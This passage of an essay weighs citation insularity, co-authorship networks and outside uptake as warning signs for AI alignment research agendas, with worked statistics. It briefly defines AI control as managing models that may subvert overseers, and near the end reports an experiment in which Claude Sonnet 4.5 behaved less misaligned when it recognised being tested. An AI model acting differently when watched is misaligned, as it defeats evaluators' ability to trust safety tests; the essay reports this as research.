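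Still, an expert list includes work that conference records barely show. *AI control* is the study of how to get useful work out of AI models that may be trying to subvert their overseers. The conference survey found nine papers on it in eight years, while the 2025 edition of the review lists 22 outputs in one year. The review is the best available starting point for calculating a warning sign for a single agenda, provided that someone checks the agenda's entry and adds what is missing.

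### What the databases record

After listing the papers, an analyst can look up their references, venues and funders. ETO's Merged Academic Corpus is a good guide to the available records because it combines OpenAlex, arXiv, Semantic Scholar (a free database with reference lists and some full texts) and two other sources. It covers more than 280 million articles and counts citations from patents, which help measure uptake.

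It has large gaps, though. ETO reports that 51 percent of the articles have no abstract, 25 percent have no venue and 21 percent have no author. These figures cover every discipline, and recent AI papers are probably better documented. But data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete, and those years are a large part of a young agenda's history. When the sources list several venues for one article, ETO keeps the one that comes last in dictionary order. This could distort a count of papers in dedicated venues, though it does no harm to most studies.

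A bigger problem for alignment is that the corpus records a citation only if both the citing and the cited work are in its sources, and none of the five sources is an archive of forum posts. Suppose an alignment paper has 40 references, of which 10 are to forum posts by the alignment community, 10 are to the community's papers and 20 are to outside work. Its true intra-field share is 50 percent. If the corpus drops the forum posts, the share falls to 10 out of 30, or 33 percent, and the community looks less insular because so much of its work is on its own website. The corpus also omits the links inside the forum posts.

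Google Scholar covers more of the web, but Google offers no bulk download of its citation data, and its coverage of forums has been patchy. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a short LessWrong post, complained that academics had no easy way to cite either site. The writer of gwern.net replied that he had got his pages into Google Scholar by adding hidden tags with details such as the title, author and date.

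LessWrong has since added tags of this kind, and *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* (2025), a page of short posts by one user, has them for its author and title. Tags make it easier for Google to index a page but don't guarantee that it will. In 2022, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, found only about 48 of its pages in Google Scholar (*Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*). One of them suspected that Google had found those pages because academic papers cited them. If so, a sample of indexed posts would exaggerate how much academics use the forum, because it would omit the posts that nobody cited.

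Reports that AI companies publish only on their own websites have the same problem, unless the company also posts them to arXiv or a database finds them through someone else's paper. Work that stays inside a company leaves no public record. The Shallow Review separately lists active organisations with no known public safety output that year. Its authors accept that relying on public information makes their picture wrong by an unknown amount. A company that publishes little could be unproductive or could be using its results privately.

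Funding is harder to trace than citations. ETO's documentation mentions translating the names of funding organisations, but doesn't list funders among the data the corpus holds for each article. Most funding information is in the acknowledgements and has to be extracted from the text. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of known safety organisations and funders, then used a language model to check each match. It confirmed a connection for about 600 papers.

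That figure is a lower bound, because the search covered only organisations on the list and, by its authors' estimate, missed around 10 percent of affiliations. Acknowledgements also don't include the amount of money given, and company researchers don't usually thank their employer for their salaries. So the records can show which outside funders researchers thank most often, but they can't by themselves show what share of an agenda's money each one provided.

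### How much thirty papers can show

Most alignment agendas are small, so a percentage calculated from one agenda's papers would be very uncertain even with perfect records. About half of the entries in the 2025 Shallow Review list eight outputs or fewer, and only four list 30 or more. Several years' work on one agenda may come to a few dozen papers.

Suppose that 12 of an agenda's 30 papers appeared in dedicated venues, a share of 40 percent. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

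[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. With these numbers, the interval runs from 25 to 58 percent. If there were only eight papers and three of them appeared in dedicated venues, it would run from 14 to 69 percent. It would take 300 papers to narrow the interval around 40 percent to between 35 and 46.

Comparing two agendas is harder still. If 12 of 30 papers (40 percent) from one agenda and 18 of 30 (60 percent) from another appeared in dedicated venues, the difference could easily be chance. Even if both communities were equally likely to publish in such venues, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six.

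If the agenda has published only these 30 papers, the 40 percent figure is exact for the past. The interval matters when a funder uses that figure to judge how the community generally behaves or what it will do with the next grant. The interval also assumes that the list of papers is correct. In testing, a quarter of the articles that ETO's classifier tagged did not belong to the field. At that error rate, seven or eight of the 30 papers would be wrongly included.

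Citation shares also have this problem, even though each paper has many references. One author chose all the references in a paper for one purpose, so they are not independent. If they were, thirty papers with 40 references each would provide 1,200, and a share of 40 percent would have a margin of error of less than 3 points. The formula for correlated studies gives a wider margin. If the correlation between references in the same paper is 0.2, the 40 references are worth 40/(1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 4.5 independent ones. The 1,200 then count as about 136, and the margin of error is about 8 points. Papers by the same few authors also resemble each other, so the real margin is probably wider still.

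## Citation insularity: whose work a field builds on

A field gets its ideas from the papers its members read and the people they work with, which are recorded in reference lists and author lists. A community that mostly cites itself may share errors as well as methods, but it might also cite itself because it is large or because nobody else works on its problem. Insularity here concerns only what a field takes in, so a field that reads no outside work could still produce results that outsiders use.

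### Correcting for the size of a field

The intra-field citation share, the fraction of a field's references that go to its own papers, rises as the field grows even if authors' citation habits stay the same. Suppose authors choose their references from a pool of 100,000 papers and are nine times as likely to cite any given paper from their own field as one from outside it. If the field has 1,000 papers in the pool, they have a total weight of 9,000, against 99,000 for the rest, and the share is 8.3 percent. If it has 10,000, the weights are 90,000 and 90,000, and the share is 50 percent. Someone who saw only the two shares would think the field had become more insular.

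The obvious correction is to divide the observed share by the expected share, which is the field's fraction of the pool. In the example, this ratio falls from 8.3 to 5 as the field grows, so now the field seems to have opened up. The ratio overcorrects because no share can exceed 100 percent, which means that a field with a tenth of the pool can never score above 10. Comparing odds avoids this problem. If *s* is the observed share and *q* the expected one, then

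[*s*/(1 − *s*)] / [*q*/(1 − *q*)]

is 9 in both periods, which is the preference the example started with.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, proposed a measure of diversity called the Citation Field Diversity Index. If *p* is the fraction of a field's citations that go to each discipline, the index is

1 − Σ*p*²,

or the chance that two citations picked at random go to different disciplines. A field that sends 80 percent of its citations to computer science, 10 percent to linguistics and 5 percent each to mathematics and psychology scores 0.345. With a 40-30-20-10 split it would score 0.70.

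A field can score low without citing itself. Machine learning researchers who cited only other computer scientists would score zero, even if they never cited anyone in their own speciality. The index also treats all disciplines as equally far apart. *A bibliometric analysis of citation diversity in accessibility and HCI research* (Wang, Mack and colleagues, 2021) uses an alternative that gives less credit for citing similar subjects, 1/Σ*s*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between subjects *i* and *j*. If two branches of computer science have a similarity of ½, an even split of citations between them scores 1.33. If a branch of computer science and a branch of psychology have a similarity of ¼, an even split scores 1.6. Wahle's index would be 0.5 in both cases if it counted branches instead of whole disciplines.

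### Natural language processing, 1980 to 2022

Wahle and colleagues applied their measures to natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They took about 77,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's main conferences, and sorted the 3.1 million citations in them by discipline. The share of NLP's citations that went to other NLP papers rose from 5 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2020. Computer science as a whole received 54 percent of NLP's citations in 1990 and 83 percent in 2020, and most of that increase came from linguistics' share.

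The diversity index also fell, though it's unclear by how much. The abstract gives a drop from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. The body of the paper gives nearly the same figures for incoming citations, but has the index for outgoing citations falling by only 0.18, or about 30 percent, between 1980 and 2020, which would leave it at around 0.4. But by the index's formula, a field that sends 83 percent of its citations to one discipline can't score above 0.31. On any of these figures, NLP's citations became less diverse, while the average index across 23 disciplines rose by 0.08.

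During these same decades, NLP grew from a small speciality into the field that produced large language models. If a high or rising intra-field share is taken as a sign of an unproductive field, this is a serious false alarm. The same problem appears within NLP. Machine translation is its most self-citing branch, with 65.7 percent of its citations going to other papers on machine translation, compared with 6.1 percent for ethics. Yet researchers first developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation.

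Perhaps NLP succeeded partly thanks to ideas from outside the field. The papers that introduced the Transformer and GPT-3 appeared at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference that the Anthology doesn't cover. But BERT, another of the decade's most influential language models, appeared at one of NLP's own conferences, and the NLP researchers who adopted ideas from machine learning still cited each other more and more.

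Growth could explain much of the trend. When a share rises from 5 to 40 percent, its odds rise from 1/19 to 2/3, a factor of 12.7. So if the NLP literature grew about 13-fold relative to the other work NLP authors might cite, their preference for their own field could have stayed the same. Wahle and colleagues accept that growth may have been one of the causes, but they point out that other fields were growing too. They did not calculate a correction for rising publication numbers, though they didn't expect one to change their conclusions. The size of the effect depends on how fast NLP grew compared with the subjects it draws on, and NLP was tiny in 1980.

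NLP's present level of insularity also looks worse given the field's small size. By 2022, the share of its citations that went to its own papers had reached the average for the 23 disciplines, but a field as small as NLP would normally be expected to cite itself less. Even linguistics, the smallest of the 23, has more than eleven times as many papers.

This is hard to quantify because the expected share depends on which papers are in the pool. NLP papers are about 0.04 percent of the 209 million papers in the full dataset, so a share of 40 percent is roughly 1,100 times what random citation would produce. But that calculation assumes that a paper on machine translation is as likely to cite any given paper on heart surgery as one on NLP. A sensible pool would contain only papers that could have been relevant, and choosing them requires judgment.

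Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, looked at where new authors publish, counting those who started with at least three first-author papers on NLP. The proportion who published mostly at the field's own conferences fell from 84 percent in 2019 to 74 percent in 2024, while the proportion who published mostly at general machine learning conferences rose from 5 to 21 percent. An analyst who kept using the Anthology as the field's boundary would count a growing part of NLP as outside work. The measured share of citations within the field could then fall even if researchers kept citing the same colleagues.

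### Centralised communities and drug-gene claims

Stronger evidence that closed communities are less reliable comes from biomedicine. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, studied 51,292 published claims that a drug or other chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared each claim with data from a programme in which robots had tested thousands of compounds on human cells, and counted it as replicated if the data showed a change in the same direction. By this measure 55.6 percent of the claims replicated, compared with about half expected by chance.

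To study communities, they narrowed the sample to 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and for which the robots' experiments had shown a consistent effect. They measured how centralised each claim's community was by applying the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to the number of papers per author. The coefficient is zero if everyone who worked on the claim wrote the same number of papers about it, and rises if a few people wrote most of them.

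The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds for claims from the least centralised (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). If 80 percent of claims from the least centralised communities replicated, about 59 percent of claims from the most centralised would. Danchev and colleagues also estimate that a widely supported claim studied only by a centralised community is about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

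They also measured how much the papers on a claim overlapped in their references, which is closer to citation insularity. Claims with the least overlap had about 5.5 times higher odds of replicating than claims with the most. But when they put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the number of supporting papers accounted for most of the effect. So shared references may predict failure to replicate mainly because they are common when the same people keep publishing on the same claim.

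This doesn't prove that centralisation makes results wrong, because outsiders may try to confirm a false claim, fail, and move on without publishing, which leaves only the original team writing about it. That hardly matters for a warning sign, which only has to correlate with unreliable results. Scale is a bigger problem, because the communities in this study formed around single claims, usually with two or three papers each, and Danchev and colleagues didn't test whether a whole field with the same structure produces less. They could also check the claims against experiments run by robots, and alignment research has nothing comparable.

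### Co-authors in AI safety

The largest study of this kind for AI safety is Roytburg and Miller's analysis of 6,442 conference papers across AI safety and AI ethics. They used co-authorship rather than citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, *homophily*, the fraction of collaborations in which both authors belong to the same group, was 83.1 percent.

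That number needs a baseline too. With two groups of roughly equal size, about half of all collaborations would fall within a group even if people chose their co-authors at random. The labelling also raises the figure. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors automatically share some keywords. An author with only safety keywords can't have written a paper with an author who has only ethics keywords, since the paper would give at least one of them both kinds. Collaborations across the divide must therefore involve authors with both kinds, whom the study apparently assigned to one side.

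Roytburg and Miller tested their results against two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. One keeps all the collaborations but shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of collaborators but changes who those collaborators are. Homophily was higher in the real network than in either model. But neither model reproduces the tendency of co-authors to get similar labels, so the tests don't show how much of the difference comes from the labelling.

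The null models are most useful for checking the study's other main result. The abstract says that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics, and the version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 repeats this. The detailed results give the figure for authors instead. The 5 percent of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. The figure is 86.4 percent with shuffled labels and 77 percent with randomised collaborators. So most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics, but arises because a few people have many co-authors and short chains tend to run through them.

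The distances between people are better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. This gap is real but smaller than the near-total separation that the headline figures suggest.

A split between safety and ethics doesn't show that an alignment agenda is insular, because the agenda could draw heavily on statistics, security engineering and neuroscience without any contact with AI ethics. This network includes only people who work on safety or ethics, so it can't show whether safety researchers also work with people from those other fields on other topics. The sample also excludes preprints and forum posts, and so leaves out the researchers who seem most likely to be isolated.

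In 2026, social science PhD students mapped a much smaller sample and found a more connected field. They chose 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, with 1,815 authors in total. Chains of co-authorship linked over 95 percent of these authors to one another. This is a weak test of how connected the field is, because one shared author joins two groups and these papers have at least nine authors on average.

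The students also reported an assortativity of 0.087 between institutions, apparently by type (university, company or non-profit). Assortativity is 0 if collaboration is unrelated to the labels and 1 if no collaboration crosses them. Roytburg and Miller's figures imply a value of about 0.66 for safety and ethics. Both results can hold, because people can work easily with other types of institution while staying within their subject. But the students selected papers that practitioners regard as the canon, and well-known papers probably have better-connected authors. One reader pointed out that a single training programme had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole sample.

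Neither study examined what AI safety papers cite, so the intra-field citation share of alignment research remains unmeasured.

### The dispute over interpretability

The most detailed complaint about a single agenda concerns *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, argued in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that people who came to the subject from AI safety were working in isolation and had reinvented or renamed existing ideas. For example, he thought explaining a network as a readable program amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which other computer scientists already studied.

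One commenter found much of this interesting but thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word. The commenter argued that understanding small mechanisms in detail could pay off in ways that are hard to predict, and that it was far from obvious that the work required program synthesis. Another reader linked to a defence of putting old ideas in new terms. Casper replied that this can be productive but often isn't. He thought the safety community's work on *polysemanticity*, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things, had caused lasting confusion, and that ignoring program synthesis had led to a lot of unproductive work on toy problems.

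Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, tell the history behind this dispute. NLP researchers had been examining the insides of language models since about 2016, and had a popular workshop by 2018. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was studying image models and wanted to distinguish his approach from methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. His approach was new in computer vision. But Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that when his group turned to language models in 2021, its goals and methods continued what NLP researchers were already doing, and that many newcomers didn't know this.

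Their clearest example is *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies activity from one run of a model into another to find which parts affect the output. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the mechanistic community, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two NLP papers had used it in 2020. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the NLP workshop, complained publicly that another paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier work.

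Both sides contributed to the isolation. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared their results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know these existed, and the newcomers may have taken their absence for lack of interest. Still, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with going beyond earlier studies when it discovered *induction heads*, parts of a model that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. They also say it more often checks its explanations by intervening in the model.

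The main harm from isolation here was probably duplicated work and repeated mistakes. NLP researchers had already learned from their own mistakes with *probes*, simple models trained to read information out of a network's internal activity. Without proper controls, some probes seemed to find more linguistic information in random numbers than in a trained model. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, much of the newer work on probes, and on the related sparse autoencoders, is open to many of the same criticisms. The newcomers could have avoided some of these problems had they known the older literature, though they still made discoveries without it.

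Saphra and Wiegreffe rely on examples and public complaints and do not count references. Even a count could easily have missed the problem if it measured only the intra-field share. Suppose that mechanistic papers cite plenty of work on computer vision and neuroscience but nothing from the NLP researchers who study the same models. Their intra-field share would be low, which would suggest that they draw widely on outside work. If the analyst instead drew the boundary around all interpretability research, the two communities would count as one field and the share would not reveal the gap between them. A better test would be to list the older papers on the same methods and count how many of the newer papers cite any of them.

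There has been more contact since. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has Casper and Nanda among its authors, along with people from AI companies, non-profits and several universities. Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting of academic and industry researchers organised by two AI companies, Goodfire and Anthropic. Still, the charge of insularity persists. Commenting on an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed that the community puts too much emphasis on fast progress within its existing paradigm and too little on checking its assumptions.

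### Calculating the share for one agenda

Researchers can already calculate the raw share for a small field. Wang and colleagues did something very similar for research on technology for disabled people. They started with 836 papers that Mack and other researchers had selected by hand for an earlier survey, got the references from open databases, and found a subject for 89.7 percent of the 21,464 works cited. For an alignment agenda with 30 papers and 40 references each, someone could classify all 1,200 references by hand in a week or two, and could include the forum posts that the databases leave out.

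The expected share is a bigger obstacle because it depends on which papers count as relevant. Suppose 15 percent of the agenda's references go to its own 30 papers. If 3,000 papers were relevant enough to cite, the expected share is 1 percent, and the odds of a reference going to the agenda's own work are 17 times what random choice would give. If only 300 were relevant, the expected share is 10 percent and the odds are just 1.6 times as high. The agenda's critics will naturally prefer the larger pool, and its members the smaller one. The members may be right when the problem is new, because there may not be much else to cite.

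Comparing agendas avoids some of this argument. If several agendas draw on the same literature, dividing each one's share by its number of papers ranks them in the same order whatever the size of the pool. The agendas should be about the same age, since a new one has few papers of its own to cite. Small differences would mean little, because the margin of error for a share of 15 percent is about 2 points if all 1,200 references are independent, but about 6 points if references in the same paper have a correlation of 0.2. A funder could then ask researchers on the most inward-looking agenda which outside work they had considered and why they didn't use it. Given the example of NLP, cutting the agenda's funding because of the number alone would be a mistake.

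## Uptake by other fields: who uses the results

*Uptake* is the citation or use of a field's results by people outside it. Economists mostly cite other economists, for example, but economics has uptake because researchers in many other subjects cite it. If a field's results are real, outsiders should eventually find some of them useful, so a long absence of uptake looks like a warning sign.

### Counting citations from outside

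The simplest measure of uptake is the share of a field's incoming citations that come from outsiders, but this share also depends on how often the field's members cite each other. Suppose a research agenda receives 300 citations a year, half of them from outside. If its members' citations of each other fall from 150 to 50 a year, the outside share rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though outsiders cite the agenda no more than before.

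Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, avoid this problem by starting from the other disciplines' reference lists. They call citations from other disciplines *extramural*, and ask what fraction of the references in sociology, for instance, go to economics. The rate for a citing discipline is

Σ*w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is the fraction of journal *j*'s references that go to economics and *w*ⱼ is a weight based on how often the discipline's leading journals cite journal *j*. The weights add up to one. If a journal with a weight of 0.8 sends 5 percent of its references to economics and another with a weight of 0.2 sends 10 percent, the discipline's rate is 6 percent.

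In the most recent years studied, up to 2015, economics received just under 30 percent of the references in finance, about 13 percent in operations research and about 1 percent in psychology. It was the most cited social science in 7 of the 16 other disciplines and roughly tied for first in two more. But economics was one of the more insular social sciences, so an analyst who looked only at economists' own references would have misjudged their influence.

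These rates also depend on how readily the citing discipline cites other fields at all, so Angrist and colleagues compare how often sociologists cite economics with how often they cite political science. For an alignment agenda, one could likewise compare how often the same outsiders cite it and another agenda of similar size and age.

Angrist and colleagues count critical citations as influence, because the critic thought the paper was worth answering. That seems fair for economics, but it would make cold fusion look more useful to other fields than it was, since many of the outsiders who cited the original claim were reporting that they couldn't reproduce it.

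### Diffusion and collapse in biomedicine

Neither measure accounts for how far the citations travel. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger et al., 2025) measured this distance for 28,504 biomedical subfields, using nearly 1.9 million papers and more than 80 million citations. Each subfield consists of one article by a prominent scientist and the papers that PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, lists as related to it. The average subfield has roughly 67 papers, or more if subfields overlap, so these subfields are closer in size to alignment agendas than to whole disciplines.

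Kang and colleagues first placed the papers in a *scientific space*, where papers with similar subject headings are close together, and a *social space*, where papers are close if their authors belong to the same networks of collaborators. Each space represents a paper as a vector of 100 numbers. The distance between two papers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

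For each year, they then averaged the distances between a subfield's papers and the papers that cited them in that year or the previous one. They call this average the *diffusion index*. A subfield cited only by its authors' close collaborators has a low index in the social space, even if it receives thousands of citations.

Kang and colleagues defined a collapse using the two-year change in a subfield's citations, *c*(*t*) − *c*(*t* − 2), where *c*(*t*) is the number of citations the subfield receives in year *t*. They subtracted the subfield's average two-year change and divided by the standard deviation of its changes. A subfield collapsed if the result was in the bottom 0.5 percent for all subfields and years, which meant below −2.64, and if attention kept falling on average afterwards. For example, if a subfield's two-year changes average +10 with a standard deviation of 40, a loss of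 100 citations over two years gives −110/40, or −2.75, which is below the cutoff. By this definition, 4,480 subfields collapsed, or 15.7 percent.

They compared each year's diffusion with the chance of a collapse the following year, allowing for the subfield's age, size, growth and citations. When social diffusion fell from one standard deviation above the mean to one below it, the odds of collapse were 74 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 111). For scientific diffusion, their coefficient implies an increase of about 50 percent.

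Who cites a subfield seems to matter more than what subject they work on. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the errors that close-knit groups can share. Irrelevance to another subject, by contrast, doesn't make a result worse, as with a breast cancer treatment that has no bearing on heart disease.

They illustrate the index with two papers. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group reported that the heart contains stem cells that might regenerate its muscle. The paper had 887 citations by the end of 2019, 55 percent of them from the first five years. The citing papers did not become more distant over time in either space. Researchers outside Anversa's network came to doubt the claim, and Harvard later found falsified or fabricated data in the group's work.

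The second paper, published in 2000 by the immunologist Tasuku Honjo and others, helped found cancer immunotherapy, which treats tumours by releasing a natural brake on the immune system. Only 12 percent of its 2,469 citations came in the first five years, but increasingly distant teams then took it up. Honjo and James Allison won the 2018 Nobel Prize in medicine for this line of research. After five years the stem cell paper had about 490 citations and the immunotherapy paper about 290, so anyone choosing between them by citation count would have chosen the wrong one.

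But Kang and colleagues picked these papers after they knew how both had turned out. They also calculated the trends from citations up to 2019, a year after Harvard called for the retractions. So the comparison doesn't show that a funder could have told the two apart in 2005. The analysis of all the subfields is much better evidence, because it uses diffusion from the year before each possible collapse.

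### A 74 percent increase in a small risk

Collapses are rare in any one year. Among subfields with middling social diffusion, 86.3 percent reached the age of 20 without one, which would mean a yearly risk of about 0.73 percent if the risk were constant. Centring an odds ratio of 1.74 on that figure gives a yearly risk of about 0.56 percent for a high-diffusion subfield and 0.97 percent for a low-diffusion one. Over twenty years, the risks are about 11 and 18 percent, so most low-diffusion subfields would still avoid a collapse.

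The extremes differ more. By age 20, 22.5 percent of subfields in the bottom tenth for social diffusion had collapsed, compared with 9.1 percent in the top tenth. Suppose a funder with 1,000 subfields flags the bottom tenth. About 22 of the 100 flagged subfields will collapse, but so will about 119 of the other 900. The funder will therefore have flagged only about 16 percent of the subfields that collapse, along with about 9 percent of those that don't. These figures are rough because a subfield's diffusion rank can change from year to year.

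Even a perfect predictor of collapse would miss many of the fields a funder should worry about, because a collapse is a sudden loss of attention and a self-sustaining field keeps getting attention whether or not it produces results. Parapsychology would count as a success by this measure if its citations stayed steady. Progress can also cause a collapse, as it did in polywater research when scientists corrected a mistake. Other subfields might collapse because their members solved the problem or someone found a better technique. The sample also begins with articles by prominent scientists, so it probably contains few obscure fields that survive because their members pay attention to one another's work.

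Kang and colleagues found that collapsed subfields were less likely to lead to clinical applications, which suggests that collapse is related to usefulness. Yet papers in more than 80 percent of collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six such grants by the end of 2019. The number of new grants had peaked about seven years before the collapse, and if it had continued on its earlier trend, it would have reached zero about three years after the collapse.

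This is a sign that funding can outlast wider interest, but part of the delay may just be the time between winning a grant and publishing a paper that mentions it. Some of the money may also have been well spent, since the scandal that damaged the reputation of cardiac stem cell research also hurt researchers who had been studying heart regeneration more rigorously.

### Ideas travel less than they used to

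A low diffusion index may also reflect when the work appeared. In *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, Berkes and Gaetani (2026) identified new concepts in biomedical abstracts from 1980 to 2009 and looked for papers that used them within ten years. They measured how widely a concept spread by how much the abstracts that introduced it differed in meaning from those that adopted it. On average, concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less widely than those from 1980. If spread follows a bell curve, an average concept from 2009 would have spread more widely than only about a third of the concepts from 1980.

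Berkes and Gaetani tested whether the decline arose because all biomedical papers had become more alike, by replacing the real adopters with random papers from the same years and subject areas. The decline disappeared with the random papers, so general similarity can't explain it. They think that ideas now rest on more specialised knowledge and that scientists describe them in more technical language. In their data, concepts introduced in plainer words spread further, including to the fields whose vocabulary they shared.

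This evidence covers only biomedicine, but it is a good reason to compare an alignment agenda with work from the same years. Kang and colleagues do this by standardising diffusion within each calendar year and subfield age. Comparing a 2024 agenda with neural network research from the 1980s could make the agenda look isolated when it is ordinary for its time.

### Who cites interpretability

The best evidence on whether other fields use alignment research comes from studies of interpretability, although many of the papers in those studies have little to do with alignment. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) started with papers from two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023 and followed citation links to build a network of 185,384 papers. The conferences sort their papers into tracks, including one for interpretability and analysis, and a classifier assigned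 the remaining papers to similar categories.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track. The same was true of other tracks, and interpretability's share was not unusual. This is evidence against the charge that nobody else reads interpretability work, but it doesn't show that the work is unusually useful.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people who work on language processing. Of the 61 percent who did not work on interpretability, 60 percent said it gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research but still possible. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect on progress lower than others did. The sample was small, and because the respondents volunteered, it probably overrepresents people who care about interpretability.

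Interpretability's influence on the field's most cited papers is less clear. Semantic Scholar's citation labels classify 22 of the 50 most cited papers outside the track as "highly influenced" by at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential outside work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. That may be right, but they don't give the same count for other tracks, and 22 out of 50 could be high for a single speciality. They also found that about a third of the outside papers highly influenced by leading interpretability work proposed new methods.

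Their definition of interpretability is broad and includes studies of where models fail. They left out work that appears only on forums or company blogs, including a lot of mechanistic interpretability research. So their results describe the uptake of an academic speciality that overlaps with an alignment agenda.

Researchers outside computer science rarely use mechanistic methods. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2025) used a language model to classify 2,009 papers on interpreting natural language processing (NLP) models. Among papers from 2023 and 2024, mechanistic work made up 10.6 percent of NLP papers that did not use large language models and 15.2 percent of those that did. In fields outside computer science, such as medicine and economics, it made up about 2.5 percent of papers, whether or not they used large language models.

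Calderon and Reichart attribute the gap partly to what outsiders need. A doctor usually wants to know why a system gave one patient a diagnosis, and has little use for knowing how its internal components work. Outsiders also choose methods that come in convenient software packages. Low uptake by other fields is therefore weak evidence that mechanistic results are wrong, especially if the intended users are AI developers.

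High uptake can also mislead. Of the recent outside papers that used large language models, 48.7 percent interpreted the models through explanations in ordinary language, which researchers can get by asking the model to explain itself. Calderon and Reichart find this worrying because it is doubtful that such explanations describe how the model reached its answer. Outsiders seem to have adopted the method because it is easy, and a user who receives a plausible explanation may never find out that it is false.

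### Calculating uptake for one agenda

Anyone can use an open database to find the papers that cite an agenda, then sort them by hand into those from inside and outside the field. The outside share will probably be too high, because these databases omit citations in forum posts, which come mostly from insiders. If 100 outside papers, 100 inside papers and 100 inside forum posts cite an agenda, the outside share is 33 percent, but it would be 50 percent without the posts.

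One popular paper can also distort the result. Suppose an agenda has 30 papers and 600 citations. Half of the citations go to a single paper, which gets 80 percent of its citations from outside, while each of the others gets 30 percent. The overall share is 55 percent, although 29 of the 30 papers are well below that. It isn't obvious whether the overall share or the typical paper's share matters more, since one useful discovery can justify a lot of unused work. A funder should probably look at both.

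Measuring distance is also feasible. Berkes and Gaetani used a commercially available language model to turn abstracts into lists of numbers, and the same method would work for alignment papers. But the measure is sensitive to wording. When they had a language model rewrite one abstract in plainer language with the same content, the new version was 0.196 away from the original, about three times the whole decline they found between 1980 and 2009. Differences in writing style average out over tens of thousands of concepts but might not over thirty papers.

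### Interpretability inside AI companies

Citation counts leave out engineers who use a method without writing a paper about it. Use in products, technical standards and software is harder to count, but it can be better evidence than citations if someone loses money or time when the method fails.

Google now uses probes, an interpretability method, in public versions of Gemini, its main language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the ones Google deployed. Probes cost little to run because they read internal activity that Gemini produces anyway. In tests, the best probes did about as well as a separate language model that read every request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two, with the language model checking only the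 cases where the probe was uncertain (less than 10 percent), produced fewer errors than using either alone.

This is real use with measured benefits, but the probes have limits. Those trained on short requests did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues redesigned them, and the improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes also address misuse by customers, while much mechanistic research aims to find out whether a model itself has goals its developers didn't intend.

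Developers have also begun to use interpretability for that purpose, according to their system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and risks. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a round-up of safety research, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced audits based on mechanistic interpretability. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic says it experimented with several interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment, including sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, includes analyses of the model's internal activity during misaligned behaviour.

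A system card can mention a method that affected no decision, so a change in what the testers believed is stronger evidence of uptake. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review posted on LessWrong, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that removed an internal signal associated with the model recognising a test. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0 to 8 percent. If the experiment removed only that signal, the score of 0 partly reflected the model's awareness that it was being tested.

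Google and Anthropic were both using methods that their own researchers had helped develop. The product and testing teams may be outside the research agenda, but they work for the same companies as the researchers and can ask them for help. Uptake would be more impressive if a company without an interpretability group adopted the same tools and kept paying for them.

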